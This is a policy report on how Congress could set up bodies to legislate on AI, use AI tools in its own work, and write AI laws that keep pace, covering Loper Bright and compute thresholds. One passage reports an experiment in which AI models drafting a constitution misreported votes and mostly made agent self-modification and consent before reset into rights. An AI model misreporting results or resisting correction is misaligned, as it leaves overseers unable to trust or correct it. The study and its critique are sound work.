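| Task force | Members whom party leaders choose | Party leaders | No | No |
| Commission | Mostly outside experts, sometimes members too | Congress, normally by statute | Only if the statute allows it | No |
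| Select committee | Members of one chamber | That chamber, by resolution | Only if the chamber allows it | Only if the chamber allows it |
| Joint committee | Members of both chambers | Both chambers, by concurrent resolution or statute | Only if the chambers allow it | Very rarely |

A select committee's powers depend on the resolution that creates it. The House select committee on competition with China, which began work in 2023, can issue subpoenas but cannot report bills. An earlier select committee on climate change could do neither. The House and Senate intelligence committees, which are also select committees, can do both.

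Each form also needs different votes. The House has no filibuster, so its Democratic majority could create a select committee on 3 January, in the rules it adopts for each new Congress. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster a resolution to create a committee, and Democrats will have 56 of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. If the resolution also changed the Senate's standing rules, for example to give a joint committee permanent authority over AI bills, ending debate would take two-thirds of the senators voting. A commission that requires a statute also needs the president's signature, although Congress can include it in a larger bill that the president wants to sign.

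### The proposals of late 2026

Two Democratic senators called for a Senate select committee in September. Ruben Gallego wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer after a researcher quit Anthropic with a warning that the industry was rushing to build AI that improves itself. He wanted a committee with members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to produce "actionable legislative recommendations" (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). It would start with the new Congress and hold hearings on national security, workers, children, elections, energy and other subjects. Gallego argued that Congress doesn't have to settle experts' disagreements about timelines before acting. Ben Ray Luján also wanted a bipartisan select committee, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith,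 2026), published on 29 September.

On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He said the Senate "should consider" a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep pace with the technology, but did not specify the powers. He also hoped the committee would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". This partisan aim is awkward because the committee needs at least four Republican votes.

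A new committee takes attention, and possibly bills, away from the existing ones, so their chairs have reason to resist it. Hickenlooper tried to reassure them by writing that it could "complement" their work. The next day, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to act. Schumer's spokesperson gave the chairs the leading role, telling Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, that Schumer had worked for months with incoming Democratic chairs on an AI agenda for January. The spokesperson did not mention a select committee.

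In response to Hickenlooper, Van Hollen proposed a bipartisan joint committee. Because AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate, he wanted one place where members could hear a range of experts and develop legislation, while the existing committees continued their oversight. He also wanted to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment. The plan lost its most powerful potential sponsor when Schumer defeated him in the Democratic leadership election on 1 December (Jalonick and Cappelletti, 2026, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*).

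However, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who had supported Van Hollen, called on 7 December for a joint committee with "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". Slotkin (2026) gave the 1940s committee on nuclear energy as the model. No committee can pass a law by itself, so she presumably meant the power to send bills to the floor of both chambers, which the nuclear committee had.

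In November the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, which starts from the narrower danger of automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. The think tank considers the threat large and urgent enough for Congress to "act decisively", and prefers a joint select committee. Such a committee could help if time is short, because members of both chambers could hear the same evidence and settle their differences before a bill reached either floor. Existing chairs might also accept it more easily because its subject is narrow. But the Senate would first have to approve the committee, and Congress would then have to decide whether it could report a bill or only recommend one.

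Zoë Baird, a senior fellow at the same think tank and a former adviser to the commerce secretary, would bring in outsiders. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission of congressional committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest representatives and independent experts. It would have six months to make an initial report on four questions:

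1. What should the federal government do about AI, what can it do already, and what must it urgently build? This includes any emergency action it can take in the meantime.
2. What responsibilities should fall on the companies that develop AI and those that deploy it, and how should the government enforce them?
3. How should developers, federal agencies and allied governments share information, so that regulators see risks before they cause harm?
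4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird would have the government require safety reviews and place independent reviewers inside AI companies "right away", without waiting for the commission's answers. She published the plan in October, so that a commission starting at once could report to the new Congress by spring.

Other senators had already proposed commissions. *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban* (Rundle, 2026) reports that Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, planned a bill in March to create one on federal AI policy, days after the Trump administration barred Anthropic from government business. News From The States describes a bill from Cruz and the Democrat Raphael Warnock for a commission on the ethics of AI and its threats to human dignity. That bill went to the Commerce Committee.

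The least formal option is a caucus. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that members formed a new bipartisan one on AI. Forming a caucus requires no vote, and its members can meet potential cosponsors, invite experts and agree on which bills to support. But a caucus can't force a company to answer a letter or require a committee chair to schedule a markup.

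House Democrats also have their own commission, a party group without legal powers. Its three co-chairs are Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone also help to lead it, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission*, from Lofgren's office. Lofgren is the senior Democrat on the science committee and Pallone on the Energy and Commerce Committee, so they would normally become chairs in January. If they agree on a bill in the commission, they can move it through their own committees without creating a new body.

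### Which parts the sponsors left blank

The checklist for legislative content applies to these bodies with small changes. Enforcement means the power to compel testimony and documents, and the trigger is the start date.

| Element | Hickenlooper | Gallego | Slotkin | Baird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Senate select committee | Senate select committee | Joint committee | Commission |
| Who sits | Senators, number not given | Senators of both parties, number not given | Members of both parties and chambers, number not given | Committee leaders and outsiders, number not given |
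| Duty | Help the Senate keep pace with AI | Hold hearings and recommend legislation | Produce laws and oversee the industry | Answer four questions |
| Power to compel evidence | "Power", not defined | Subpoenas | "Full power", not defined | None given |
| Money | "Resources", no amount | None given | None given | None given |
| Start date | None given | Start of the new Congress | None given | As soon as possible |
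| Review or end date | None given | None given | None given | Initial report after six months, no end date |

None of the four proposals includes a budget or a number of members. Some of these gaps are normal in a letter or an opinion article, and House or Senate lawyers could fill them quickly. It is harder to settle whether a committee could report bills to the full chamber. Gallego's committee would only recommend legislation, and Hickenlooper does not say whether his could report it. Baird does not say who would appoint the commissioners, which matters because an AI company with a seat would help write the rules it has to follow. A statute could require commissioners to disclose their investments and stay out of decisions that affect their employer.

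Subpoena power is a weaker reason for a new committee than it was before the elections. In August, when Democrats were in the minority, several wrote to AI companies with demands, and The Next Web summed up the results as "No hearing. No subpoena. No rule." From 3 January, Democrats will control every standing committee and its subpoena power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) already tracks plans to investigate AI companies, data centres, Nvidia and the White House's ties to the industry. The remaining case for a special committee is coordination. Without it, an AI company's chief executive might testify to five committees in a month and never face follow-up questions from anyone who had read the earlier answers.

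### What earlier bodies led Congress to enact

Slotkin's nuclear example involves two committees. In October 1945, less than three months after the atomic bombings of Japan, the Senate set up the first, a temporary special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat, and sent it all Senate bills on atomic energy. The committee heard from physicists as well as generals and drafted the Atomic Energy Act, which put the technology under civilian control. President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, unusually soon for a major statute from a new committee.

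That Act created the second body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. It could report bills to both floors, and the new Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The joint committee was responsible for both the 1954 law that let private companies own reactors and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the industry's liability for a nuclear accident.

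Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned the subject well, but many also became champions of nuclear power, and other committees had little authority to challenge them. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977 and divided its work among several others. An AI committee with the same control over legislation could move bills quickly, but AI companies could focus their lobbying on it. AI is also a much wider subject than nuclear technology was. In 1946 the federal government owned nearly all of the country's nuclear technology, whereas a committee that controlled every AI bill would be writing rules for hospitals, banks and schools. Van Hollen's observation that AI touches every committee is a good reason to coordinate their work rather than hand the whole subject to one of them.

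The most relevant precedent for a joint select committee is the one Congress created in 2011 to cut the deficit, which failed. Its twelve members, six from each chamber and split evenly between the parties, had just over three months to agree on a plan. Any bill that a majority of them supported would have gone on a fast track to both floors for a vote without amendments. Neither this procedure nor the threat of automatic spending cuts resolved the parties' disagreement about taxes, and the members never agreed on a bill. A similar committee on automated AI research might do better, because the parties have had less time to harden their positions, but a fast track would help only after the members agreed.

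Baird relies mainly on the 9/11 Commission, which Congress created in November 2002. Its ten members, five from each party, held no public office and could issue subpoenas. The commission published its report in July 2004, less than four months before a presidential election, and victims' families pressed Congress to act on the report. That December, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a director of national intelligence and put the National Counterterrorism Center into law.

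The commissioners had less success reforming Congress itself. They found that the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, and urged each chamber to make one committee primarily responsible for overseeing it. Both chambers adjusted their committees but left much of the oversight divided. Members were more willing to reorganize the intelligence agencies than to give up their own authority, and an AI commission that recommended a new committee would probably meet the same resistance.

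The commission took 20 months, so Baird's six-month timeline seems ambitious. She cites a private task force on information sharing at the Markle Foundation, which she used to lead. The task force began in April 2002 and produced a detailed blueprint within six months, and agencies started to follow its recommendations before the official commission finished. A private group can start without waiting for a statute or an appropriation, but it can't demand documents. Baird's other example is a commission from the 1990s that told the intelligence agencies to prepare for threats such as international terrorism. It reported in 1996, five years before the attacks, so its advice evidently did not lead to enough change.

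Congress has already set up a commission on AI, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which it created in a 2018 defence bill. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. The commission took nearly a year to produce its first report and published its final one in March 2021. It supplied draft legislative text with its recommendations, and Congress put several of these into the annual defence laws. The commission also urged large subsidies for making chips in the United States, as did many others, and Congress provided about $52 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. According to The Washington Times (2024), the commission also wanted the government to double its yearly spending on AI development until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026, but senators were still asking for that sum three years after the final report.

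The same 2018 law set up a commission on cybersecurity that included four sitting members of Congress. The commission's best-known recommendation, to create a national cyber director in the White House, became law within ten months of its report. Members who had helped write the recommendations could also sponsor them, which is a reason to include committee leaders, as Baird's plan does.

### Do such bodies build agreement or postpone action?

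In the autumn of 2023, Schumer and three other senators held a series of closed AI Insight Forums to educate the Senate. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists investors such as Marc Andreessen alongside Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main labour federation, and Stella Biderman of the open-source research group EleutherAI. In May 2024 the four senators, as the Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap. It took up the earlier commission's target of at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence. (Jalonick (2024) reported this as $32 billion over three years.)

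The roadmap "encourages" appropriators and committees to consider a long list of ideas, but it gives them no deadlines and contains no bill. Patrick Gaspard, then president of the Center for American Progress, welcomed the bipartisan agreement but titled his statement *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans*.

The House had an AI task force in 2024, co-chaired by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. On 17 December, 17 days before that Congress ended, it published a 253-page report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The task force's members thought it "unreasonable to expect" a final word on AI policy that year (Fox News, *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*) and advised Congress to take an incremental approach.

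The charge that Congress was postponing action has some merit here. Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* quotes the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complaining that the report lacked "enough detail about how or when" Congress would create the frameworks it described. A member who didn't want to vote on AI in 2023 or 2024 could truthfully tell voters that a bipartisan group was studying it. By June 2025, Congress still had not passed any broad AI law.

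But the same advocacy group also wanted the task force to continue. The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* credits it with a "foundation of shared understanding" across parties and committees, and warns against losing that knowledge. Lieu defended the task force similarly in Government Technology, saying that consensus on AI was hard to find but that members with widely differing political views had produced a report with a "shared vision". Some effects have lasted. Lieu now helps lead the House Democrats' AI work, and Obernolte is the only Republican sponsor of the bill for a new technology office.

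It is hard to say how much the forums and the task force delayed legislation, because many Republicans opposed regulation and no broad bill was close to passing. They probably built some agreement but could not turn it into law, because the roadmap and the task force's report depended on committees that were free to ignore them. McMahon's committee, by contrast, could report its own bill. The national security commission on AI supplied text that defence legislators could insert in their bills, and public pressure and an election helped the 9/11 Commission.

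A House resolution could fix this in two or three pages. It might create a select committee of 16, with each party's leader naming eight members from the standing committees that handle AI. The select committee could issue subpoenas and would have to send a draft bill by 31 July 2027 to the standing committees, which would have 60 days to amend it. After that, the bill could go to the floor without them. The resolution would provide $5 million a year, end the committee on 3 January 2029, and state that other AI bills need not wait for it. An equal split between the parties could produce deadlock, as it did in 2011, so the resolution might let each party submit its own text if the committee missed the deadline.

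The 60-day limit would be the hardest part to pass, because it would stop standing committee chairs from quietly letting the bill die. But Democrats will have at least 258 seats in the House, so the resolution could pass without any Republican votes even if 40 Democrats, including every chair, opposed it.

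## Can legislatures use AI to strengthen their own work?

Creating a new committee or technology office takes votes and money, but congressional staff can already use some AI tools. These tools mostly compare, sort and summarize text, while Andrew Hall's plans for political superintelligence are much more ambitious.

### Comparing a bill with existing law

Many bills are mostly instructions for changing older laws, such as "strike 'may' and insert 'shall'". Mark Takano's 2023 bill for a technology office amends the 1972 Act this way. To understand such a bill, an aide has to find the old law, make each change by hand and read the result.

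When a user uploads a draft, the House's Comparative Print Suite automatically displays the existing law with the draft's changes marked. The House Clerk's office demonstrated the finished version in June 2026, according to First Branch Forecast's *Congressional Modernization Reaches a Point of Maturity*. Every House member can use it, and about 80 Senate staff are testing it. Charlotte Lee, who worked on the software, told a House hearing that it prompts the user to check any change it can't work out, according to First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*. That is safer than guessing, because an aide would probably miss a wrong guess in a long bill.

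A second CRS tool, the Text Analysis Program, finds bills with similar wording dating back to 2013, even when that wording is part of a longer bill. An aide with an idea for an AI bill can see who has already proposed something similar. CRS experts still check many of the matches.

Other legislatures use AI to look for legal conflicts. Noveck's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* describes Chile's CAMINAR, which checks proposals against the constitution, and Brazil's Ulysses, which flags conflicting amendments and matches bills with experts. Noveck gives no error rates for either. Whether a bill violates a constitution is often disputed, so a lawyer still has to review what the software flags.

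### Summaries, and the Library of Congress's $5.4 million request

CRS also writes a summary of each bill. Members have introduced more than 14,000 bills in this Congress, and CRS has 12 people to summarize them, according to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*. That is over 1,100 bills each. CRS has tested AI on this work for years but still has a backlog of thousands of bills.

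The Library of Congress, which includes CRS, wants $5.4 million in fiscal year 2027 for its own AI platform. Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian, presented the plan to House appropriators in March (Newlen (2026), in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*). The platform would start with two services, one using legislative data for CRS and the other helping to catalogue the Library's collections. The main reason for the platform is that the Library now uses publicly available models and can't safely give them confidential data, such as a member's question to CRS about an unannounced bill.

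Newlen has also said that CRS can't accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI, thinks this standard could leave an expensive platform unused, because no AI system is right every time (Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Wilson has a point, since a missing summary doesn't help anyone, but members trust CRS and may vote based on what it writes. CRS could publish AI summaries with a clear label and have its staff start by checking those for bills heading to a vote, since most of the 14,000 bills will never get one.

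If the Library had its own platform, it might still run a company's model. Newlen told senators about a recent conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, though it was not detailed. Using a company's model would make Congress depend on a company it may need to regulate, and could also make it depend on the president. If CRS had relied on either of the models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026, the Commerce Department's letter would have shut down one of Congress's research tools. The Library should therefore be able to switch models quickly, and its contracts should forbid suppliers from keeping its data.

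Better software also won't fix slow procedures. According to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*, CRS can wait hours, days or weeks for bill data before it starts work, whereas the Congressional Budget Office starts from any official copy it can find. CRS's managers could change this procedure without buying anything.

### Sorting letters and public comments

Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, or about 150,000 per member. AI can remove duplicates, group the rest by subject, and separate suggestions from opinions. This could save a lot of labor, since the British government estimates that 25 analysts need three months to process a public consultation with 30,000 responses.

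The best example in a legislature is Brazil's Senate, which has invited the public to submit questions for committee hearings since 2015. Staff choose the most useful ones for the chair, and now use AI to group similar questions and pick out unusual ones. People sent 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023 and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024. Noveck reports that senators responded to roughly 90% of them. For 2024 that would mean about 140 responses per hearing, which seems too many unless senators answered the questions in groups. These figures cover the whole programme, so they don't show how much the AI contributed.

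Reading messages faster doesn't help if nobody acts on them. Residents of Madrid submitted over 28,000 proposals to the city's online platform in seven years, and the city enacted one. Each proposal needed the support of 1% of the population and then faced a long wait.

Noveck therefore recommends that Congress ask narrow questions. In one pilot, a committee would ask the public for questions to put to witnesses, and each person would have to explain why their question matters and provide any evidence. In another, a committee would publish a draft bill and ask where the wording is unclear or what effects it might have. If the bill required companies to report any incident in which a model "enters a computer system without permission", an engineer could point out that this wouldn't cover a model that damages a system it was allowed to use. The committee would later publish which suggestions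 it had adopted and why. Noveck says Congress could start such pilots within weeks at little or no cost.

AI summaries can contain errors here too. St. Louis used an AI tool to sort residents' ideas, and the tool linked each finding to the original comments so that staff could check it. Staff can use such links to catch invented comments, but to find out what a summary leaves out, they would have to read a random sample of the letters.

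Lobbyists can use AI to write thousands of letters that look different, which defeats software that searches for duplicates. Legislatures can partly defend against this by asking for evidence, because repeating a fact in a thousand letters doesn't make it stronger.

### Will AI lead to more detailed laws?

The first known law written by AI came from Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 2023. A city councillor had ChatGPT draft a bill about stolen water meters, and the council passed it without knowing that AI had written it.

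In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Schneier on Security, January 2025), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue that AI will let legislatures write much more detailed laws, leaving less for the executive to decide. They say Congress has growing reasons to want detail. It tends to specify more when it doesn't trust the president, and one study of laws from 1993 to 2014 found that major laws were 65% more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on unclear laws gives Congress another reason. They also argue that AI can easily supply the detail, because one model can draw on some knowledge of almost every subject and keep track of thousands of pages. They think a single tool could help an office as much as several extra staff.

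AI could also catch drafting mistakes. In 2015, the Supreme Court heard a challenge to the Affordable Care Act that was based on four badly chosen words and could have cost more than 7 million people help paying for their health insurance. The biotechnology commission's two drafts, for a science adviser and a technology team, each contain a wrong cross-reference that a program could probably have found in seconds.

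Divided government will return in January 2027, which will test the argument. But a detailed bill could still face a veto, and negotiators often reach agreement by leaving the wording vague. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that members also like to leave hard decisions to someone else.

An office that lacks expertise can use a chatbot to turn a member's wish to "do something on AI" into a 40-page bill in minutes. The bill would define a dangerous model, but nobody in the office would have chosen that definition or be able to defend it at a markup.

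Using AI to draft detailed bills could make Congress less dependent on lobbyists. Sanders and Schneier cite research showing that the state legislatures with the fewest resources copied the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. With AI, their members could write more of their own. But lobbyists can use the same tools to write amendments to every bill that affects a client, and committee staff have to find every loophole because a lobbyist needs only one.

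Easier drafting would also produce more bills. Members already have too little time to study legislation, as most senior staff said in the 2016 survey, and AI doesn't give them more time. A committee might do better to use AI to examine a few important bills closely than to write more of them.

### An experiment with AI lawmakers

In *Can AI agents make law?* (October 2026), Ricaud and Galushko tested whether AI could draft law for a situation with few precedents. They asked models to write a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each session, a single model played six or seven characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a secretary who was supposed to be neutral. The characters made proposals, debated and voted. Half the sessions included an adversary called the Hegemon, and half took place in a world that humans could enter. Across 40 sessions,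 models from six families produced 627 clauses.

The clauses read like law, and the models' constitutions shared a core of basic rights. All 40 banned "digital slavery", for example. Most clauses adapted familiar human rights to AI, but a few were more original, such as a requirement to get an agent's consent before resetting it to an earlier version.

The details were much weaker. Of the 86 clauses about shutting down an agent, only 18 specified who could do it. Another 27 required "due process" or something similar without naming anyone to provide it. A constitution can leave such matters to later laws, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution doesn't name a court either, but the same gap in a statute would leave nobody to enforce the rule.

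The models also did not distinguish, in any session, between an agent that learns from experience and one that rewrites its own goals, though a real AI law might need to. Of the 49 clauses about agents that modify themselves, 41 made self-modification a right.

The debates did not make the proposals more original, and some expected disagreement did not occur. In two of the six families, the Hegemon voted for every clause. The secretary also misreported some votes. The digital rights expert supplied 36% of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to one character, apparently because its file came first alphabetically, so it always spoke first. An office that asked several AI advisers to debate a bill could therefore get a one-sided result without noticing.

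The experiment has limits as a guide to ordinary lawmaking. It included no human drafters for comparison, and Ricaud and Galushko suggest that the debate format may have left little room for courts and remedies. OpenAI's entry was GPT-OSS, a model anyone can download, rather than its strongest system. A stronger model with more precise instructions might well do better. The task didn't ask for any mention of humans, and only 13 of the 40 constitutions mentioned them, so a congressional office should tell the model exactly what a bill must contain, starting with who enforces it.

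### Following what agencies do

Congress could also use AI to check how agencies carry out its laws. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that agencies need experts to deal with complicated problems, but the experts' decisions are hard for Congress, courts and the public to understand. The law usually addresses this by requiring agencies to explain themselves at length, which produces more text than most people can read. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation to change one number, the limit on fine soot.

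Caputo thinks AI could make such records much easier to examine. A committee aide could ask which assumptions the new limit depends on, which comments disputed them, and whether the agency answered. Agencies also use AI themselves, and the government's 2025 inventory lists more than 3,600 uses. Caputo wants agencies to keep a file on the purpose, tests and versions of each system they use in a decision. Caputo is arguing about what AI could do, and accepts that the tools would need testing in each field.

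The nearest working example is outside Congress, at the American Governance Institute, whose staff write First Branch Forecast. The institute is using software to match the reports that agencies must send Congress with those in a public collection. The law requires nearly 3,300 reports. The collection held about 1,060, but roughly 400 of those weren't on the list of required reports, so at most about a fifth of the required reports had a match. Some of the others may have gone straight to a committee, but Congress would still struggle to tell which agencies haven't submitted required reports.

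AI can't analyze documents that an agency refuses to hand over. In 2026, some agencies did not answer GAO's emails about its audits, according to a report that First Branch Forecast cites. A committee would need a subpoena or control over the agency's budget to get the records.

### C-TECH and the money for AI tools

The POPVOX Foundation wants the House to create a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH, to help staff use the tools the House has approved. In its first phase, a team of six would train staff, hold office hours, visit offices and write practical guides. Wilson asked for $1 million to cover all costs, or about $167,000 per team member. C-TECH would be modeled on the small House office that advises members on whistleblowers.

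C-TECH would not study AI policy or advise on AI bills, so it could not replace a technology assessment office. But many staff don't know which AI tools they may use or how to start. The House began AI training in February 2026, but Microsoft taught the classes while the House was rolling out Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. An independent team could tell staff when a rival product works better or when they shouldn't use AI at all.

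| Proposal | Money requested | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| C-TECH | $1 million | Train House staff and help them adopt AI tools |
| Testing fund | $650,000 | Let eight support offices and agencies each compare at least two AI products |
| Faster security reviews | $500,000 | Hire reviewers and speed up approval of low-risk tools |
| Library of Congress platform | $5.4 million | Run AI on confidential legislative data and catalogue records |
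| Participation Innovation Lab | No amount given | Run public consultations for committees and members |
| Congress.ai | No amount given | Build a public AI model trained on legislative data |

The first three requests come from Wilson and the last two from Noveck. The money for security reviews may matter most, because the House can take over a year to approve a new tool, and the company may have replaced it by then.

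Wilson and Noveck disagree about whether Congress should build its own model. Noveck fears that well-funded interests will use advanced AI to write amendments and lobby on a scale that Congress can't match, and wants a publicly accountable model. Wilson warns that a custom model bought through a multiyear contract would be out of date on delivery. Congress could address much of both concerns by owning the secure system and the data, and renting or downloading whichever model works best at the time.

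Congress has so far paid for little of this. FedScoop reported that an earlier spending package encouraged legislative agencies to try language models. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the bill that House appropriators wrote in spring 2026 gave CRS $3.6 million more than the year before and kept the House's modernization account at $4 million. But First Branch Forecast found that the bill mostly left out the investments in data and AI that witnesses had asked for. Appropriators recently approved four projects from the modernization account. One would put constituents' messages into a common format, and the others deal with digital signs, flag requests and military academy applications.

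The text that appropriators released on 8 December would provide far more money, but the increases Nehls describes are mainly for offices and committees to spend on staff. Congress had not passed the text that day, so none of the six proposals had received any money for 2027.

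## How can a law keep up with AI after it is passed?

Software can help Congress write an AI bill, but the pacing problem remains once the bill becomes law. To deal with it, drafters can write the details into the statute and amend them when they go out of date, or set the purpose and limits in the statute and delegate the details to an agency.

Members of Congress vote on statutory details in public, and a new administration can't change them on its own. That is a good reason to put the most important choices in the statute, such as whether the government may block a model at all. But amending the statute takes the same votes as passing it, and opponents can use an amendment to reopen the rest of the law. An agency can change a rule without a vote in Congress, and its staff can follow the technology full time. Its freedom depends on how Congress words the delegation, and that wording now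 matters more than it used to.

### Vague wording after Loper Bright

From 1984, a federal court that found a statute unclear had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judges preferred another. Lawyers called this Chevron deference, after the case that began it. It meant Congress could leave a term vague and expect the agency to decide what it meant.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A federal agency had made some Atlantic herring boats pay for the observers they carried, at up to $710 a day. The fisheries statute let the agency require observers but didn't specify who would pay for them on those boats. The lower courts had deferred to the agency. The Supreme Court held that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves.

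Suppose Congress requires safety tests for "powerful AI models", and the Commerce Department decides that this includes a small model trained on a large model's answers. Before 2024, the department would probably have won in court if its reading was reasonable. Now a judge would decide what "powerful" means, perhaps two years after the model came out. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it. But an agency regulating AI will often have to change its view, which could reduce that weight.

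Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, used AI as an example during oral argument, saying that any future AI law would have gaps because Congress "can hardly see a week into the future" on the subject. Marci Harris of the POPVOX Foundation recalls the remark in The Hill's *A year after Loper Bright, Congress has failed to step up* (2025) and reports that lower courts cited the decision more than 400 times in its first six months.

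But Congress doesn't have to foresee everything, because it can still explicitly delegate decisions to an agency. The Court accepts that a statute may expressly let an agency define a term, fill in the details of a scheme, or regulate within a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". One of its examples, which is close to AI incident reporting, is a law that requires nuclear companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". An AI bill could similarly require reports of any "dangerous incident, as defined by regulations that the Secretary of Commerce shall issue". Judges would then check that the definition stayed within Congress's limits and that the department had good reasons for it, but they would not write their own definition.

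*After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) points out that courts also still defer to agencies on many questions of fact. If the department found that a model could break into a power company's network, a court would probably not retest the model.

Express wording may not protect every delegation. Under the major questions doctrine, Congress has to be especially explicit when it hands over a decision of great economic or political importance, and the power to keep a leading AI model off the market would very likely qualify. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, also count among the decision's open questions how courts will use it to police grants of discretion. (Mulvey worked on the fishermen's briefs.)

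### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

AI laws often define which models they cover by how much computation was used to train them. Before training begins, a company knows roughly how much computation it will use, so it can tell whether the law will apply. The EU's AI Act puts extra safety duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations.

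Suppose a law covers models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the amount at which a worrying skill first appears. If the computation needed for that skill halves every year, then after three years a new model could have the same skill with 1.25 × 10^24 operations, an eighth of the threshold, and the law would not cover it.

The halving rate is an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic. The real rate is uncertain and probably differs between skills, so the table also gives a slower and a faster rate.

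| Time since the skill appeared | Halving every two years | Halving every year | Halving every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.1 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 years | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

At any of these rates, developers can almost immediately train a model with this skill without reaching the threshold. The rate still determines how many developers can afford to train such a model without being covered by the law.

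The Chinese company DeepSeek raised this problem in practice, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in its analysis of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, was among the best open models of its time. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each piece of training text.

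### Letting an agency change the number

The EU lets the European Commission amend the threshold. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission drafts the change, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months. At the assumed rate, the computation needed for the skill would fall by about 16% in three months and 29% in six, so a new threshold would be slightly out of date by the time it took effect but still far better than the old one.

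The Commission judges when a change is necessary, so it can also leave the power unused. The figure was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, nearly two years after the Act entered into force.

California gives its agency less power. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the strictest duties fall on those with annual revenues over $500 million, according to National Law Review. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update these definitions. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training if the law would cover them, whether outsiders could verify this, and how simple a definition would be to apply. But it only reports to the legislature, which must pass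 a bill to change the definitions. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. By then, at the assumed rate, the skill would need half the computation it needed when the department made its recommendation.

An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. SB 53 leaves that decision to elected legislators, who respond more slowly.

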